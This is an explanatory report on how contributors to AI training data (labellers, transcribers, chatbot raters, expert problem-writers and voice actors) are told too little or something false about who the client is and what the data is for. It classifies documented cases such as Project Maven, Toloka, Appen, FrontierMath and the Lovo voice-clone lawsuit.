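# Misrepresented purpose in data collection for AI, and how contributors could detect it

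## How paid data work reaches AI developers, and what counts as misrepresenting its purpose

AI systems learn from data, much of which people produce for pay. They draw boxes around cars in photographs, type out recorded speech, pick the better of two chatbot answers, write hard problems in their own field, and record their voices and faces. A contributor here means anyone paid for such work, whether as an employee, a freelancer or a worker on a crowdsourcing site. The client is the organisation that buys the data and decides what to do with it. The client usually buys through a vendor, a company that recruits contributors and supplies their data, often through its own website. The end use is the product or activity that the data ultimately serves, such as a voice assistant or a surveillance tool.

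Contributors can rarely tell from a task how the data will be used. Someone who outlines pedestrians in street photographs may be helping to train a car to brake or a camera to track people, and the task looks the same either way. Contributors therefore depend on what others tell them. Some have been given a false purpose, and many more have been told nothing. It can be hard to establish which happened in a given job, because the work passes through several companies and each may know less than the one before it.

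### The kinds of work

Labelling, or annotation, means attaching to a piece of data the answer that a machine should learn to give. A contributor might draw a box around each item of clothing in an image and pick a category for it. The developer then trains a model on thousands of these labelled images until it can predict the labels for new ones. The rules are the difficult part. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of an investigation by The Verge, describes a clothing task that excludes clothes on toy dolls and leaves people wondering whether to label suits of armour and reflections in mirrors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US contributors and interviews with 15 of them. One contributor who had labelled satellite images asked the researchers, "what are those used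 for?", and wanted to know that the end product was "not something horrible".

In transcription, contributors turn recorded speech into text and may also tag other sounds. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) gives a siren and a laugh as examples. The developer trains a speech recogniser on the recordings and the text, and it learns to produce text from speech. Transcribers listen to real people, so they sometimes learn more than labellers do about where the data came from, but they still cannot tell whether the recogniser will be used to write captions or monitor phone calls.

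Developers use ratings of chatbot answers in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contributor types or receives a prompt, reads two answers and marks which is better, commonly on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the developer reduces each mark to a winner and a loser, then uses the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until the reward model scores its answers highly. The winning answer only has to be better than its rival, so it may be incorrect. Ratings help most when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, so a rater may well be reading an unreleased version of the client's product without knowing whose it is.

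As models improved, vendors began to hire people with professional training. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and holders of doctorates who grade models' answers, and put Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion. Other experts write questions that current models get wrong, and supply the right answer and a rubric, which lists the points that earn marks. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this to designing a bar exam, and notes that developers use the rubrics both to train models and to evaluate them. The expert who writes a rubric cannot see which of these it is used for.

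In recording work, contributors supply their own voices, faces or actions as data. They read sentences aloud, upload selfies with different facial expressions or film themselves moving about. Some record how they debug code or switch between applications, so that software agents can learn the steps. Tech Policy Press describes a project that paid US citizens $25, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7, for images of identity documents without telling them where the documents would go. Unlike a labeller's judgement, a recorded voice or face continues to identify the person it came from, so any later use matters more to that person.

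### From the client to the contributor

An AI developer that wants its next chatbot to answer medical questions more cautiously might hire a vendor to supply ratings. The two settle the instructions, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as intricate documents full of corner cases. The ratings then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and a contract worth half a million dollars counts as small. At this point the client's staff know which model they are training and what they hope to improve, but they may not know where the model will be used or whether the ratings will be used at all. A model that handles medical questions can end up in a hospital's software or an insurer's call centre, and according to the book, clients probably spend millions of dollars on ratings that never reach a finished model.

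Information about the end use is first lost between the client and the vendor. The vendor needs the instructions, the schedule and the price to do its job, but it does not need to know which product will use the model, and the client has commercial reasons not to disclose it. This account is inferred from what the work requires, since the contracts are seldom public, and some clients surely tell their vendors a good deal.

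The client's name gets one step further, to the vendor, which has to know whom to bill, but it tends to stop there. Contracts often limit what outsourcing firms can say about their big technology clients, according to Rest of World's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (2025). Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found from public sources that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediaries between them, including 18 used by Amazon. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

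The vendor then posts the work on its platform, the site where contributors find and complete tasks, without naming the client. Outlier, the platform of the vendor Scale AI, gives clients and projects code words such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, reports that most contractors do not know who the clients are. They sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to talk about the work, and one language specialist said that the company strictly forbids them even to discuss their suspicions. AlgorithmWatch learned from an internal document that Google was a client. Contributors may not recognise the vendor either, since platforms often trade under another brand. Labelbox runs Alignerr, as Silva notes,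 and Arends and Cleary, two journalists who studied thousands of Mindrift's job postings, trace that platform to Toloka.

More intermediaries can come between the platform and the worker. An expert's first contact may be a recruiter such as Crossing Hurdles, whose LinkedIn post opens beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, employs some raters itself and hires others through at least seven staffing firms. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) needed former employees' help to trace 17 firms across 43 countries, because the firms change names and conceal what they do. Some describe their business only as call-centre services, and a person who labels data may have a contract as a "customer service representative". The chain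 can also be wholly informal. The Decoder reports that Chinese AI companies recruit Kenyans through Google Forms, organise them in WhatsApp groups and pay by mobile phone, and that the workers often do not know the company's name.

Workers in some contracting chains do know who the client is. Bitter (2026), in *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, interviewed four contractors about Uber's AI training business. Three knew that they were working for Google, and one could name the project. Google's search raters at the vendor Telus also know the client and a fair amount about the purpose. One told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he compares the results of two versions of the search algorithm.

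A vendor can also describe the purpose to contributors in general terms. The dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which NVIDIA released, came from people hired by two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, which obtained everyone's consent to the use of the data for model training. This purpose is accurate but very broad, because the data is public and anyone can train a model on it. Hiring people directly removes the vendor but doesn't fully solve this problem. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers recruited people on the freelance marketplace Upwork with an offer that described the task and the data. The data-use agreement, however, was the standard one for all of their organisation's annotation projects on Upwork, which limits how specific it could be about any single project.

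### How many contributors there are, and how many know their client

Nobody has a reliable count of the workforce. AWU-CWA and TechEquity acknowledge this and estimate "likely tens of thousands" for the companies that build the large general-purpose models. Vendors' own figures run much higher. When the privacy organisation noyb filed complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026, its *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* put Outlier's freelance workforce at more than 900,000. Amazon advertises over 500,000 independent contractors on its crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. These figures cannot be added together, because many people hold accounts on several sites, and having an account does not mean having work. Outlier's general manager said in 2025 that tens of thousands of people had earned money there in the past year. Growth since then may explain part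 of the gap between that number and noyb's, but idle accounts probably explain more.

Oxford Economics estimates that there were about 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024, after correcting for people who use several platforms. The estimate is based partly on data from Scale AI, which hosts the report. Larger figures include other kinds of work. The World Bank's estimate of 154 to 435 million covers online gig workers of every kind, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) cites a figure of 1.9 million Kenyans in digital labour, not all of whom are data workers. AFP's "millions of people" feeding information into AI models around the world is a journalist's phrase rather than a count, though it may well be right if it includes everyone who has ever done a few tasks.

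There seems to be no direct survey evidence on how many contributors know their client. Oxford Economics asked 914 Outlier contributors about their backgrounds, motives and career hopes. Results so far from WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of Kenyan data workers with 57 responses, cover pay, hours and stress. The closest evidence is a survey of 134 Kenyan data workers in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, in which 79 (59%) reported having worked directly for a major technology company. OpenAI was mentioned most often, 51 times, followed by Meta with 35 mentions.

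The 59% figure does not show that 59% of respondents knew their client, because the question covered whole careers and a person who once knew of a single client would count. "Directly" is also doubtful, since the big companies mostly buy such work in that country through outsourcing firms. Half of the respondents had also done content moderation, the screening of posts on social media, where workers can see on screen who the client is. Pidoux and colleagues met the same ambiguity. Of the 68 people who named an employer, 15 ticked Facebook or Meta, several of them alongside an outsourcing firm, and the researchers could not confirm who had employed the four who ticked Meta alone. The interviews and surveys do support the conclusion that moderators and search raters often know the client, while people who label images or rate unnamed chatbots often do not.

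### Five situations

Contributors can misunderstand the purpose of their work, or not know it at all, in different ways. An invented job, outlining pedestrians in street photographs, can illustrate each of them.

*Misrepresented purpose* is a false or misleading account of the end use or the client, given to contributors who rely on it. The plainest form is a false statement, for example if the vendor writes that the outlines will train cars to brake when the client has ordered them for a system that follows individuals from camera to camera.

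Now suppose the client plans both uses, mostly the tracking, and the vendor writes only that the project "helps vehicles to avoid pedestrians". The statement is true, but any ordinary reader will conclude that the job is for road safety, because the vendor has chosen to mention only the use that suggests this. A misleading partial statement also counts as misrepresented purpose, since the contributor relies on it just as they would on a false one.

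A vendor that writes only "outline every person in the image" has not told the contributor what the work is for. This is *incomplete disclosure*, which means leaving out some or all of the purpose without saying anything false or misleading. It also covers vague accounts, such as "to train computer vision models", and the use of code names and unnamed clients, so most of the secrecy in the chain above is incomplete disclosure and not misrepresentation. Whether withholding a purpose can be justified is a separate question, which research ethics discusses at length. An omission that misleads nobody when the vendor says nothing about the purpose can become a half-truth when the vendor describes part of it. For example, leaving out the tracking system misleads almost everyone who has just read about safer cars.

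In a *change of use*, the contributor was told the truth, but the data was later used for something else. For example, a client might want the outlines for cars, then sell them two years later to a maker of surveillance cameras. The term applies only if nobody had planned or stated the new use when the data was collected. If the client already had the sale in mind, the case is one of silence or a half-truth, depending on what the contributor was told. An email from the week of the order can therefore change a job's category.

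Finally, contributors can misunderstand a project's purpose without anyone in the chain having done anything wrong. A vendor might state clearly that its client makes security cameras, but a contributor who skims the page thinks of video doorbells. Or a forum rumour might attribute the project to a famous carmaker. But if the vendor hears the rumour and lets it stand because it brings in recruits, that is at least incomplete disclosure.

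Whether a purpose has been misrepresented depends on what information reached the contributor and what that information was about. A vendor can therefore misrepresent a purpose while believing everything it writes. The African "customer service representative" has a contract that misdescribes the job, but someone who spends the day labelling images knows that the work is not customer service. The job title misrepresents the purpose only if it leads the worker to a false belief about the client or the end use.

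### Five questions to ask of any job

1. What did the contributor hear, from whom, and in what words? Exact wording decides between silence and a half-truth, so a screenshot is worth more than a memory.
2. What use did the client plan at the time, and what use did anyone make of the data later?
3. Would the difference have changed a reasonable contributor's decision to take the job, or the price?
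4. Who in the chain knew about the difference?
5. Did the contributor agree to open-ended use?

The first two questions place a job among the five situations. The question about a reasonable contributor's decision separates serious cases from trivial ones, and there is some evidence of what these workers care about. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 54% of respondents were concerned about surveillance, and 52% believed that they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs. An Outlier contributor objected to the work being used for warfare and policing. A false account that hides one of these uses is serious, while one that names the wrong shopping assistant probably wouldn't change anyone's decision. Price needs separate attention, because some people would accept the true purpose but charge more for it, as a voice actor might for a recording that will be used to imitate her.

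Who knew about a misrepresentation determines who is responsible for it, but does not affect whether it counts as one. Agreement to open-ended use can cover a client's silence about a purpose or a later change to it, depending on the contract's wording and the law where the contributor lives. Under this test, it does not excuse a false statement. Someone who agrees to "any use in speech technology" after being falsely told that the recordings are for captions has still been misled, however broad the clause. Contributors usually know what they were told, whether it mattered and what they signed, but other people hold the evidence of what the client planned and who knew of it.

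In a simple case, a platform asks for transcripts of telephone calls "to build captions for deaf callers". The client's order, which the vendor's project manager has read, is for software that scores call-centre staff on politeness. The vendor therefore knew the stated purpose was false when it wrote the posting. Many reasonable people would turn down work that helps employers monitor staff, some of them because they have worked in call centres. This is a misrepresented purpose, and the vendor is responsible for it, together with the client if it approved the posting. The contract lets the client use the transcripts for "speech technology", but that does not excuse the false description.

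In the next case, a chemist writes 40 problems with worked solutions for a client whose name she never learns. The vendor tells her that the problems will be used to test how well a model reasons, and at the time the client intends only that. A year later the client trains its next model on them, as her contract allows. This is incomplete disclosure about the client, followed by a change of use. The change might well have mattered to her, because training on her solutions, unlike testing with them, makes a model better at her own job. She might have asked for more money. But nobody told her anything untrue, and she had agreed to open-ended use, so her complaint is with the terms. Her position would be much stronger if the client had planned from the start to train on her work. "Test" would then have been a half-truth, and the question would be whether the vendor knew it.

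The hard case is when the vendor does not know the end use. For example, a small company orders video of 2,000 people walking, sitting down and carrying bags. It specifies camera angles, clothing and lighting but not the purpose, and the vendor does not ask. The vendor's recruiter writes "Help make fitness apps smarter" on the job page, which seems a sensible guess. The company is actually building a system that recognises people by their walk at the entrances of buildings, and it never sees the job page. Contributors sign a contract that permits "any AI research and development".

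The job's purpose was misrepresented, even though nobody lied. The recruiter's sentence caused the misunderstanding by making a definite, false statement about the end use. Many contributors would have refused or charged more had they known that the video would train a system to identify people without their noticing. The vendor's fault was presenting a guess as a fact. Had it written "our client has not told us what the video is for", the job would have been a case of incomplete disclosure, and contributors could have decided whether to take the risk at that price.

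The client's share of the responsibility is harder to determine. It made no statement to anyone, and the vendor's recruiter was not acting on its instructions. But a company that orders video of 2,000 strangers walking can expect somebody to tell them something about the reason, and only the client could have made sure that the account was true. If the client had instead told the vendor that the video was for fitness apps, and the vendor had passed this on in good faith, most of the responsibility would have moved to the client. The contributors would have read the same sentence and been just as wrong about the purpose, and they could not have told from the job page which of the two had happened.

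## Labelling, transcription and expert work whose client or use was not disclosed

In most documented cases, contributors received a short, true description of the task but were not told who had ordered it or why. Outright lies may be rarer, but they are also harder to prove, because investigators need both the wording contributors saw and evidence of the client's plans at the time, and they have seldom obtained both. In some of the best-known cases, nobody has shown that the contributors who came forward worked for the client in question.

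### Images for military and surveillance clients

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme to build software that would help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. Google worked on it, at first without announcing it publicly. In October 2017, according to emails that The Intercept obtained and reported on in 2019, Google sent satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower's contributors marked the objects in the images to teach Google's software to distinguish buildings, trees and other things. The Pentagon wanted analysts to be able to select any building on the screen and see the people and vehicles linked to it.

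Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed to The Intercept at a trade show in September 2018 that the contributors did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said clients could choose whether to show their names, and most of the time they stayed anonymous. One former contributor said that a task usually came with a reason, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it, but without the name of the company that would receive the data. Such a reason could apply to a drone programme as well as to a supermarket's stock-taking app. Another former contributor remembered seeing clients' names only in a handful of situations, typically academic studies.

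More than a year passed before the labellers' part in Maven became public, through leaked emails and a salesman's comments. The Intercept had revealed Google's role in 2018. Several Google employees resigned, and others challenged the company's leaders, who had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million when internal documents projected growth to $250 million. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow, by contrast, had heard of no discontent among Figure Eight's contributors. This is weak evidence that they didn't mind, because a contributor who read about Maven in 2018 could not tell whether the images she had labelled the previous autumn belonged to it.

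Nobody has published the instructions that the Maven contributors saw. Nothing suggests that the instructions gave a false purpose, though they may have. It is also unknown how many people took part, or whether their labels went into any system that the Air Force used. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

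On Toloka, a crowdwork platform then owned by the Russian internet group Yandex, contributors could often see which company had requested a task but learned little about its purpose. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024), the platform had hosted facial recognition tasks since at least 2019, many of them from NTechLab and Tevian, two Russian companies that supply software to Moscow's public surveillance system. People in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh drew boxes around human bodies, noted what the person in a short clip was doing, or sold photographs of their own faces at $0.50 for five.

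The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) explains that reporters found these tasks because workers helped one another by sharing tips in online groups and posting instructional videos on YouTube. One image in a task for NTechLab was a security-camera still of a girls' dance class. The videos also helped the reporters date the tasks. One uploaded in September 2023 briefly showed news headlines from 4 September, after the EU had sanctioned both companies that July for their part in the repression of protesters. The story appeared in March 2024, about five years after the earliest tasks the reporters could trace.

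GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* records that Jasper Jackson, who edited the story, later told a conference that the workers "had no idea what they were feeding their data into". That fairly describes what they had been told, but the company's name was on many of the tasks, and a contributor who searched for it could probably have found that NTechLab sold facial recognition. Few people would do that research for a task worth a few cents, and fewer would find the link to Moscow's cameras. One Indian contributor learned of the link only from the reporters, and it worried him.

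The reporters did not trace any contributor's labels to the cameras or to an arrest. NTechLab had told Reuters in 2023 that the Moscow metro no longer used its software, and would not comment on the rest of the city's system. Toloka replied that both companies had contracts only with its Russian subsidiary, and that they had ordered an immaterial amount of work while it moved Russian clients to a separate platform. It did not dispute that the tasks had existed. There is strong evidence that Toloka contributors supplied data to these two companies, but weaker evidence of what the companies built with it.

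Contributors sometimes learn less than it seems from an answer about the client. In June 2019 the sociologist Milagros Miceli was doing fieldwork at a labelling company in Sofia that had recruited a young Syrian, whom she calls Fatma, from a refugee camp. Fatma was dividing satellite images pixel by pixel into trees, bushes, cars, people, roads and buildings. Miceli asked whether the pictures might show Syria. Neither woman could be certain, but Fatma said the architecture and vehicles looked familiar. She then whispered the remark that became the title of Miceli's essay, *'I hope this isn't for weapons'* (2024).

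Fatma's manager, not the client, offered an explanation. The manager told Miceli that the company had a strong policy of rejecting work related to warfare, and that a central European firm had commissioned the images to develop autonomous piloting systems for air transport. Miceli checked the client's website and found that it matched this account. However, the client also stated there that its technology was used in drones, and listed surveillance among the drones' applications.

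The manager may have been right about the project. Miceli did not establish whether the labels served aircraft, drones or both, or whether the images showed Syria. But a vendor can apply a rule against warfare only to what its clients tell it, and software that recognises roads and people from above is useful for both cargo planes and surveillance drones. If the client planned both uses and a labeller heard only about air transport, the manager could have passed on a half-truth in good faith. Fatma's whisper suggests that she had heard no explanation, or none that she trusted. The essay first appeared almost five years after that conversation and does not name the client.

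### Somali speech and Appen's military contracts

Somali transcribers at Appen could not tell from the recordings what their work was for. Appen, a vendor founded in Sydney that says it has a workforce of a million people, sold speech and text datasets in many languages to companies whose software processes, translates or transcribes human language. Reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that US military agencies had also awarded it contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020 (*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military*, Pulitzer Center, 2026).

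Most of these contracts give little detail about the final use. Between 2015 and 2017, under three subcontracts worth $287,500, Appen supplied language data for a project called "tactical language interpreter". One subcontract mentions the Rivet Joint, a surveillance aircraft that can intercept communications from 150 miles away. The reporters could not find out whether the data helped to process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the crew. Two other contracts mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations, with transcripts, for building speech recognition. The other was for an Air Force research project on the "exploitation" of speech and audio for military applications. The military classed both as advanced research and development, the stage at which it builds and tests prototypes. The reporters saw no evidence linking either to the Rivet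 Joint.

Sanctions made it hard to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a remote refugee camp in the north-west. He worked for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018 and thought the pay was good. He typed out exactly what he heard, including interruptions and background noise, from clips that sometimes came from news reports or public meetings. One clip might be two minutes of someone talking in a market, and the next would be about security in a city. The platform hid even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends discussed what the transcripts were for but reached no conclusion. Another Somali transcriber said that Appen gave instructions for the task but was secretive about its goal.

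Nobody has shown that transcripts by Ismail, or by any other contributor who spoke to the reporters, went to the US military. The circumstances are consistent with it, since he was transcribing Somali in Kenya for a company that had military contracts for Somali at the time. However, the database sold to the military consisted of telephone conversations, and Ismail remembered news reports and meetings. The research project could also have used that kind of audio, but so could any civilian customer who wanted software that understood Somali. The reporters sent freedom of information requests to several military units, and the fullest reply was 720 blacked-out pages. Appen did not respond to the reporters, or to questions from Tech Policy Press about the clients and purposes of other projects.

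Later accounts of the investigation have tended to drop this uncertainty. Three days after it appeared, Kauffman (2026) wrote in *Done Data Work?* that countless underpaid workers had unknowingly worked for the US military and contributed to systems used to surveil Palestine, Venezuela and other places. The reporters' own headline is nearly as firm, but in the article they write that workers may have been doing so. Even that possibility is serious, because hundreds of thousands of Somalis live in Kenyan refugee camps, US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007, and a refugee doing this work there had no way to find out whether he was helping them.

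Some of the secrecy was internal to Appen. All nine former managers whom the reporters interviewed said that the company guarded the specifics of its military projects closely. One of them ran teams of Somali contributors and knew that he had worked for military agencies. He generally believed that the projects were peaceful, but on one he felt that he was "part of a war somewhere" and could get no further answers. At best, he could have given contributors who asked about the purpose an honest account of the technical aim.

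The contracts go back to 2005, and the investigation came out in February 2026, about eight years after Ismail's last job for Appen. Appen could have told its transcribers more without naming any military unit. If a recording was going into a general catalogue, the company could have said that it would sell the data to companies and governments, including armed forces. A refugee from a war could then have decided whether to take part.

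### FrontierMath and the mathematicians

Experts who knowingly write problems to test AI may still not know who will own the problems. FrontierMath, from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for measuring what models can do. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which Epoch introduced in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished questions that should not have been in any model's training data.

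The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had signed NDAs, but these covered only the confidentiality of the problems. Most of them believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it, according to an online post summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions.

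A company with this kind of access to a benchmark could train a model on the problems, in which case a high score would partly measure memorization. Even without training on them, it could test different versions of a model as often as it liked and keep the changes that raised the score, so the problems would help it improve its products. A mathematician who wanted to help outsiders measure AI might not have agreed to that. Another might have accepted a nonprofit's rate but asked a wealthy company for more.

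The connection emerged on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, against 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark, but did not mention ownership or access at the time. According to the same online post, which appeared about a month later, contributors remained unaware of the connection even after the announcement. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, identifies the person who wrote the post as an Epoch contractor. The contractor complained that people choosing whether to work on a benchmark need to know if it could help to make models more capable. In the discussion that followed, one contributing mathematician was not much reassured by the idea of a written promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and asked how anyone would check it.

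Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. In a fuller statement, Epoch said it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors, without naming OpenAI, that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch acknowledged that many of them had not known this.

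Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems but not to a separate set held back for independent testing, although Epoch was still preparing that set. He reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, and no published evidence contradicts him. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was accurate but would not vouch for it before independent tests. Critics, including the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, focused on whether OpenAI had presented the score fairly. That is a side issue for the contributors, because even if the score was honest, OpenAI would still own problems they had written without knowing who the client was.

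Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements itself. It has kept the second promise, at least in outline. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, with entries up to October 2026, lists its work for OpenAI, including the benchmark and a 2026 audit of its data, as well as projects with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The page cannot show what recruiters now tell mathematicians before they work on their first problem, which is the stage at which the original failure occurred.

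Whether this counts as misrepresented purpose depends on wording that nobody has published in full. If Epoch simply left out the sponsor, its disclosure was incomplete. If a recruiter told mathematicians that the problems would remain private with Epoch, the statement was false. The case could also plausibly fall between the two, because most people told to keep the problems strictly secret so that AI companies could not train on them would assume that no AI company already had them.

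### Chatbot raters and chat operators

People who rate chatbot answers generally know they are helping to train a model, even if they do not know whose. The reporters who investigated Mindrift, Toloka's platform for this kind of work, wrote for GIJN that they had come to see its lack of transparency as deliberate.

Recruiters have also misled raters about who would employ them. In 2024, people who had worked on Google's Gemini told The Christian Science Monitor that recruiters at outside contracting firms had misled them, and a recruiter from one of these firms, Braven, promised one of the newspaper's reporters a job with Google. The complaint is serious, but a false promise of a job at Google did not mislead raters about the purpose of their ratings, because Google was the client and Gemini was the product.

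People who trained a model without knowing it are much harder to find. The best-documented candidates are paid chat operators, and even in their case it is only suspected that they trained one. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who had trained for a career in air cargo and then labelled data for the vendor Sama, took a second job as a text chat operator at New Media Services. The job was advertised as "interactive and creative communication" with customers by instant messaging. In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Asia (2025) says he ran three to five invented characters at a time, men and women, in romantic and sexual conversations with paying users, for $0.05 a message. Applicants had to accept an NDA before they could continue, and his wife believed that he was answering technical support tickets.

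Some users asked Asia whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. When he later read about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or lover, he concluded that the company was probably using his conversations to train them. He also wondered whether he was impersonating an AI girlfriend that users thought they had bought. The platform recorded his messages, tracked how fast he replied and which words kept users engaged, and attached a code to each message identifying the operator who wrote it. Several operators shared each character and had to take over from one another without the user noticing.

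All of this has an ordinary explanation too. A business that sells messages to lonely people needs records to pay its operators and to hand a conversation to the next shift, and it would measure engagement whether or not it ever trained a model. The platform regularly checked that operators were not bots, which a company would do whether it was collecting human text for training or simply wanted convincing chat. But a large archive of intimate conversations, sorted by operator and by how well each message worked, would be valuable to anyone building a companion chatbot, and the NDA would have made a sale easy to hide. The company never clarified the matter, and Asia offers no document or insider account that would settle it.

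In his preface, Asia writes that he was "impersonating and training AI companions", but where he sets out his reasons he writes "probably" and "likely". Koebler (2026) interviewed him in Nairobi, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes him without qualification as the human labour behind AI sex bots. Asia's more cautious wording is the accurate one. Asia also interviewed seven colleagues, and many operators shared his belief, but they had seen the same dashboard and had also heard nothing from the company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

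The advertisement misled applicants about the nature of the work, much as some job titles conceal content moderation. An operator discovers the real nature of the work on the first shift and can leave if he can afford to. But Asia could not have learned from the job, however long he did it, whether anyone was training a model on what he wrote.

### The cases by situation

Each case below is classified by its published evidence. A case counts as incomplete disclosure unless that evidence includes the false or misleading words that contributors relied on.

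| Situation | Case | What contributors heard | Client or use | How it came to light | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented purpose, false statement | None proven | | | | |
| Misrepresented purpose, half-truth | None proven; FrontierMath and the Syrian labellers are possible examples | | | | |
| Incomplete disclosure | Project Maven (The Intercept) | Usually a technical reason for a task, with no client named | Google, for a Pentagon drone programme | Leaked emails and an interview; more than a year | The exact instructions; any use in the field |
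| Incomplete disclosure | Toloka (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism) | Often the client's name, little about the purpose | Two Russian facial recognition companies | Workers' own tip groups and videos; about five years | A link from particular labels to Moscow's cameras |
| Incomplete disclosure | FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | Keep the problems confidential; for many, nothing about a sponsor | OpenAI owned the problems and had most solutions | A line in a paper, then a contractor's post; about a month between them | The recruiters' exact words; any use in developing models |
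| Incomplete disclosure, if the labellers heard nothing | Syrian labellers (Miceli) | Apparently nothing; the manager told a researcher it was for air transport | A firm making autopilots, also for surveillance drones | A researcher's question and the client's website; published almost five years later | Which product the labels served |
| Incomplete disclosure, with the end use unknown | Somali transcribers at Appen (Pulitzer Center) | Task instructions only | Unknown; Appen had US military contracts for Somali | Contracts and interviews; about eight years after one transcriber's last job | Any link between their tasks and the contracts |
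| Change of use | None proven | | | | |
| Misunderstanding without fault, or incomplete disclosure | Chat operators (Asia) | "Interactive and creative communication" with customers | Paid intimate chat; AI training suspected | An operator's own account | Whether anyone trained a model on the chats |

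## Voice, face and movement recordings used beyond what was promised

Voice actors have come closest to proving that a client misrepresented the purpose of data for AI, because they often deal with the client directly and in writing, and can recognise their own cloned voices. The fullest record concerns Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors who in May 2024 sued Lovo, a company that sold subscriptions to text-to-speech software. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the federal judge's decision on which of their claims could go ahead, sets out the facts as the actors alleged them, since a court has to presume at that stage that they are true. Lovo has maintained that it had permission, but it did not dispute that its own people sent the messages quoted against it.

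### The messages and the clones

Lovo hired both actors through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, from accounts that did not show the company's name. On 29 October 2019, Sage received a message from a user called "tomlsg", who the actors say was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. Before she delivered any recordings, Sage asked what he wanted them for. He replied that they were "test scripts for radio ads", that nobody outside would hear them, and that he therefore needed no rights. She asked him to confirm that they would not be broadcast, and he repeated his answer. Lovo paid her $400.

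In May 2020 "User25199087", whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to make recordings for what the employee described as internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the company would use the scripts only for that project, and the employee replied, "The scripts will not be used for anything else". Lehrman then asked whether anyone would rearrange the words for another purpose, and the employee said no one would. He handed over the files only after receiving these assurances, and Lovo paid him $1,200.

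Lovo built a clone of each voice, a synthetic copy that reads out any text a user types. It sold Lehrman's to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo also used Kyle Snow in its advertisements and tutorials, and the actors believe it was the software's default voice. At an investors' event in Berkeley in spring 2020, Lovo played a clip of Sage's original recording beside her clone, and it later posted the presentation on YouTube.

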